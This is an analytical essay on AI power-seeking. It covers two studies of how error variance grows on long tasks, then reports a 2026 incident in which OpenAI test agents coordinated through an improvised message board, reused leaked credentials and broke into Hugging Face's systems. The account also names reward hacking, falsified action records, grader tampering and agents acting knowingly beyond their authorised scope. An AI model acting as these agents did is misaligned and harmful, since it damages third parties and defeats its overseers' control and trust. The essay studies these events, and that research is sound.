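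The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question or programming task. The models all date from the first half of 2025. The longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also more inconsistent, although about as accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

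The effect of size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones. A model can become more incoherent in this sense while making fewer mistakes. If its squared bias falls from 400 to 25 and its variance from 400 to 225, its error drops from 800 to 250, but the share from variance rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Something like this happened when the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As the models grew, their ability to identify the target improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

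Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks limit how widely this inference applies, because they gave a model little opportunity to reveal a consistently wrong goal learned from a bad reward. Each task had a correct answer, and the researchers believed that none rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful degree. They acknowledge that where developers do reward the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve.

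The two studies are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over many short answers, which removes most of the variance that Hägele and colleagues wanted to measure. A system could always prefer 300 chairs to 100 and still be bad at getting them. If a plan has 50 steps, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of a ruinous mistake, the system will complete it only about 36 per cent of the time.

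A bid for control would probably need a long plan, so these errors would lower its chance of success. But models can reduce variance by checking their work or combining several attempts. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many answers made one model much more consistent, though they point out that an agent often can't undo its real-world actions and try again.

Neither study examined whether a model's mistakes on long tasks tend to favour its stated preferences. Researchers could measure this by recording how much access an agent has at the end of each run. If its mistakes left it with extra access about as often as too little, they would look like accidents. If they nearly always left it with extra access, that would be a consistent bias towards power, even if the agent gained the access in a different way each time.

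## Incidents in which AI agents took access they were not given

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using the agents to test how well its models could hack. They were not supposed to have access to the internet or to one another. Unlike the agents in most experiments, they took real credentials and ran their own commands on another company's machines.

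Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from two reports published in August. OpenAI's technical report covers how its agents got in and how the company responded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on the agents' messages to each other and their written reasoning. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says it noted any important removals.

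### A test that some agents couldn't pass

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent got a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proved it had broken in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

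Some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of them the specified flaw cannot be used to break in, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents rarely gave up. Many probed an internal server that supplied them with software, looking for a way to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents there and worked out that they could communicate by creating folders with messages as names.

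On 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible used this method to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon discovered how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that a grader would examine the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past it. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their actions and interfere with the grading. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and many of the agents that received them delegated parts of the work to others.

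### The attack

Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier attempts at such tests, which could show how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Early the next morning it uploaded a dataset designed to make a Hugging Face server reveal private information. After another agent confirmed that this worked, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in.

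That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems. Less than 13 hours later, according to OpenAI, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private collections of the company's code.

About 700 agents took part. METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent of them joined the attack. Many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

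OpenAI had missed several warnings. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents that were using the software server as a message board, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the company found that agents had given themselves administrator access to the server. It rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July. It linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, after the agents had also gained control of parts of its own research systems.

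By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work that used this family of research models. On 25 July it stopped training and running the research model behind most of the attack, along with any models derived from it.

### What the agents wanted the access for

METR had AI analysts read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
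|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These numbers are rough. METR didn't have time to check them carefully, and the analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR noticed that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Still, 97 out of 100 is a large majority, and the messages and reasoning that the investigators read themselves support the same conclusion.

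Most of the agents, then, took access as a means to a passing score. OpenAI had intended them to break in through one particular flaw, and it describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The score was only a stand-in for what OpenAI wanted to measure, so the agents could pursue it without doing the task as intended.

The behaviour of the agent that gave out the most assignments is some evidence that access was only a means to an end. It sent other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the target programs, so that they could replace those programs with easier ones. They found none, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack. METR points out that the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time instead.

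Other agents took access without a clear need for it. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems knew that an earlier search for useful records had found nothing. It carried on because some other record might contain a new idea, and because it had plenty of budget left and could help other agents. METR says that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them. They hoped to find something interesting and share it.

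This could be a vague kind of instrumental reasoning. Someone who doesn't yet know how to solve a problem may sensibly collect credentials before finding out what they give access to. But the agents don't seem to have wanted lasting control over Hugging Face, which fits Christiano's remark that they lacked the ambition to take over. One found a key that would have let it restart or delete the company's machines and decided not to use it that way because of the ethical risks, though it kept using its stolen credentials for other things.

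### Agents that gave up their own runs

The agents didn't treat their own survival as especially valuable. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs or make their tasks unsolvable, so that they could find out how the tests worked. One agent was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another still had a very large budget, but believed the grader would fail it because it had already seen the calculated flag. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it wrote. "Sacrifice rational."

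An agent that valued survival only as a way to pass its test had no reason to keep going once it thought passing was impossible, though one that valued survival for its own sake would have continued. So far, this is what the instrumental convergence thesis would lead us to expect.

But the thesis doesn't explain why the agent helped the others, since nothing it learned for them could raise its own score after its run had ended. METR also found that the agents didn't seem to free-ride, though an agent that cared only about its own score could have let others take the risks. Passing the assigned test was not the only thing that guided them. Their goal may have included other agents' success, or they may have been following a habit of co-operation, since OpenAI had trained its models to work together using an official messaging tool.

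### Was the attack in the agents' interest?

An agent with an impossible task would get nothing if it didn't cheat and nothing if its cheating failed, so any chance of success made cheating rational. If an agent had a 40 per cent chance of solving its task honestly, and would certainly fail if its cheating didn't work, it would be rational to cheat only if the cheating had a better than 40 per cent chance of working.

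OpenAI's figures fit this reasoning. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Part of the difference may simply be because agents with hard tasks work for longer and so have more time to come across the message board. OpenAI found that agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to take part.

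The agents' mistake about the grader complicates this. They would have done much better to submit the flag they had already calculated. Suppose an agent thought there was a 95 per cent chance that the grader would check its record. Submitting the flag at once would then give it a 5 per cent chance of passing. It could spend a few days looking for something better and still submit the flag at the end, so the attack would seem to have no downside. The agent overlooked the risk that its run might stop before it submitted anything, as probably happened to many agents on 12 July.

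How much detection mattered to the agents depends on how far into the future their goals extended. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents a week after it ended. Most of the runs were over by then, so detection could make little difference to an agent that cared only about its current test. But if the agents had wanted their model to stay in use, the attack would have defeated that goal, because it led OpenAI to shut down the whole model family. A system with a goal that extends over years has far more to lose from being caught than these agents did.

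### Could they judge as well as they could hack?

Taylor's account of misguided power-seeking offers one answer to the dilemma, which is that a system may act well but judge badly. Some of the agents, however, judged small risks rather well. One planned to leave behind a program that would tamper with the grading and report what it learned. It then estimated that the tampering would help in less than 5 per cent of cases, while the risk of ruining its own submission might be over 20 per cent, and it deleted the program before submitting.

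The agents' judgement about larger matters was worse. They confidently predicted when their machines would next restart, based on very little data, and were wrong. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Several believed Hugging Face might be hosting part of the test, and METR couldn't determine whether they had any good reason to think so.

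The mistake about the grader is weaker evidence of bad judgement. The agents got the mistaken belief from the benchmark's own paper, and some ran experiments to find out how the grading worked. Intelligent people with the same information might have believed the same thing.

The agents thought little about people. They often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, and at least 96 transcripts contain falsified records of what an agent had done, but almost all of this was aimed at software. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from humans, such as harmless-sounding descriptions of malicious changes to Hugging Face's code. It couldn't rule out that its AI analysts had missed clearer examples.

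The dilemma's first premise is that taking control will probably require predicting how people will respond, which these agents hardly tried to do. So they don't refute the claim that a system competent enough to take control would also know whether it should. But that claim doesn't cover systems like these, which do real damage without being able to carry out or evaluate a successful takeover.

The attack does count against a different version of the dilemma, in which a capable system refrains because it sees that its action is *wrong*. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that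 did so.

The agents' own reasoning makes it hard to believe Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". In the same article, Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. He may well be right, since an agent can know that it has no permission and still mean no harm.

Moral reasoning did stop some agents. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another found a way to send email from a machine the agents had broken into, and asked the others whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. A third objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the message was never sent. Yet the group was using stolen credentials at the time. Their scruples covered some means much better than others, as Arbital's warning about prohibitions would lead us to expect.

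### What training had rewarded

OpenAI's explanation starts with *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward during training by getting the right result in a forbidden way. Unless somebody notices, the model receives the same reward as one that followed the rules. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found several examples of reward hacking.

In one incident, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a weakness that let it reach the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page had no control for setting it. The agent discovered that it could take full control of the machine, changed the time directly and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

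The message board had a similar history. In May an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, and left a note on the software server asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and began to reply. OpenAI trained the research model while this was possible, and thinks training reinforced the habit.

These findings explain much that instrumental convergence does not, such as why the agents went straight to the software server and why they were so ready to work together. But the two explanations are compatible. Training may have taught the model that extra access tends to help when a task is blocked, in which case the model learned an instrumental strategy because it was rewarded for it. Training may instead have left the model with a habit of probing whatever it finds, whether or not this helps.

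Researchers could try to tell whether the agents were seeking access as a means or out of habit by rerunning the test with tasks that all have solutions, or by telling the agents that the calculated flag is enough to pass. Agents seeking access as a means should then stop probing Hugging Face, while agents acting out of habit should continue. METR couldn't run any experiments on the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

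When OpenAI ran models with the software and instructions that its customers use, their tendency to break into systems outside the test could fall by a factor of more than 100. This preliminary result is good news about ordinary use. It also suggests that the tendency was not a fixed goal that the models would pursue in any setting. Similarly, clearer instructions nearly eliminated resistance in some of the shutdown experiments.

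### "Rogue AI" and the instrumental convergence thesis

Agents with hundreds of different tasks all ended up seeking internet access, credentials, administrator rights and a way to change the records. This is convergence in a fairly literal sense, and people who expect AI systems to seek power can point to it. But nearly all of these agents ran on one model, and all of them were trying to pass the same kind of test. The instrumental convergence thesis is about agents with very different final goals, and the attack provides little evidence about such agents.

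The thesis is also easy to fit to the attack afterwards. If the agents had protected their own runs, we could have called it self-preservation. They gave up their runs instead, which also fits the thesis because their tasks were already lost. A critic might fairly say that a thesis this flexible couldn't have predicted the attack.

The objection succeeds against the claim that the thesis predicted this particular attack, because the thesis does not imply which company the agents would choose, how many would join or whether they would help each other. But the thesis does support some predictions that could have turned out false. Agents should seek extra access more often when the permitted route is blocked, as they did here and in the experiments on forbidden shortcuts. They should also stop pursuing access that turns out to be useless, though the only evidence for this is one agent that may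 have run out of time.

In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says he thinks the trouble is that the output of language models is unpredictable and follows no norms. He rejects the idea that such systems are devious or are inventing their own agendas. He compares letting them carry out their own plans to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog in the hope that it will tidy the garden, and says nobody should call the dog rogue if it jumps the fence and damages some cars.

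Newport is right that we don't need malice to explain the attack, and that the people who released the agents are responsible for the result. His comparison works less well for what the agents did after they got past their restrictions. Hundreds of them worked on the same plan for days, shared tools and took over work from agents whose time was running out. Their behaviour wasn't aimless, though an outsider couldn't easily have predicted the plan.

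### Other incidents, and the runs nobody hears about

Goncalves De Oliviera's *What do the latest "rogue AI" security incidents mean for businesses?* discusses cases involving models from Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. In one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was also taking a capture-the-flag security test. Goncalves De Oliviera is sceptical that these models have "gone rogue", but thinks the incidents have turned a largely theoretical worry into a practical one for companies. After an agent breaks into a company's systems, the company has to make much the same repairs whether or not the agent had a goal of its own.

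The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, such as escaping from a test, inventing results or doing things that their users didn't want. METR also mentions that agents from other companies have set up improvised message boards. These cases show that such behaviour isn't confined to one company. We can't tell from them how common it is, because nobody has published the number of comparable runs without incidents, and we hear only about incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

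Even for the Hugging Face attack, the proportion depends on which agents we count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, though METR doesn't give the exact number. The 1,200 that used the message board were 6 per cent of the total if there were 20,000 agents, or 2 per cent if there were 60,000. This share is low partly because few agents found the board. Over 90 per cent of the agents that had already spent hours on the board joined the attack, but they were already cheating together.

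The 700 agents' decisions were also not independent. Most of the agents ran on the same model and were reading the same messages, and some gave the others' participation as a reason to join. The attack might not have happened if one agent had not posted those credentials on 10 July.
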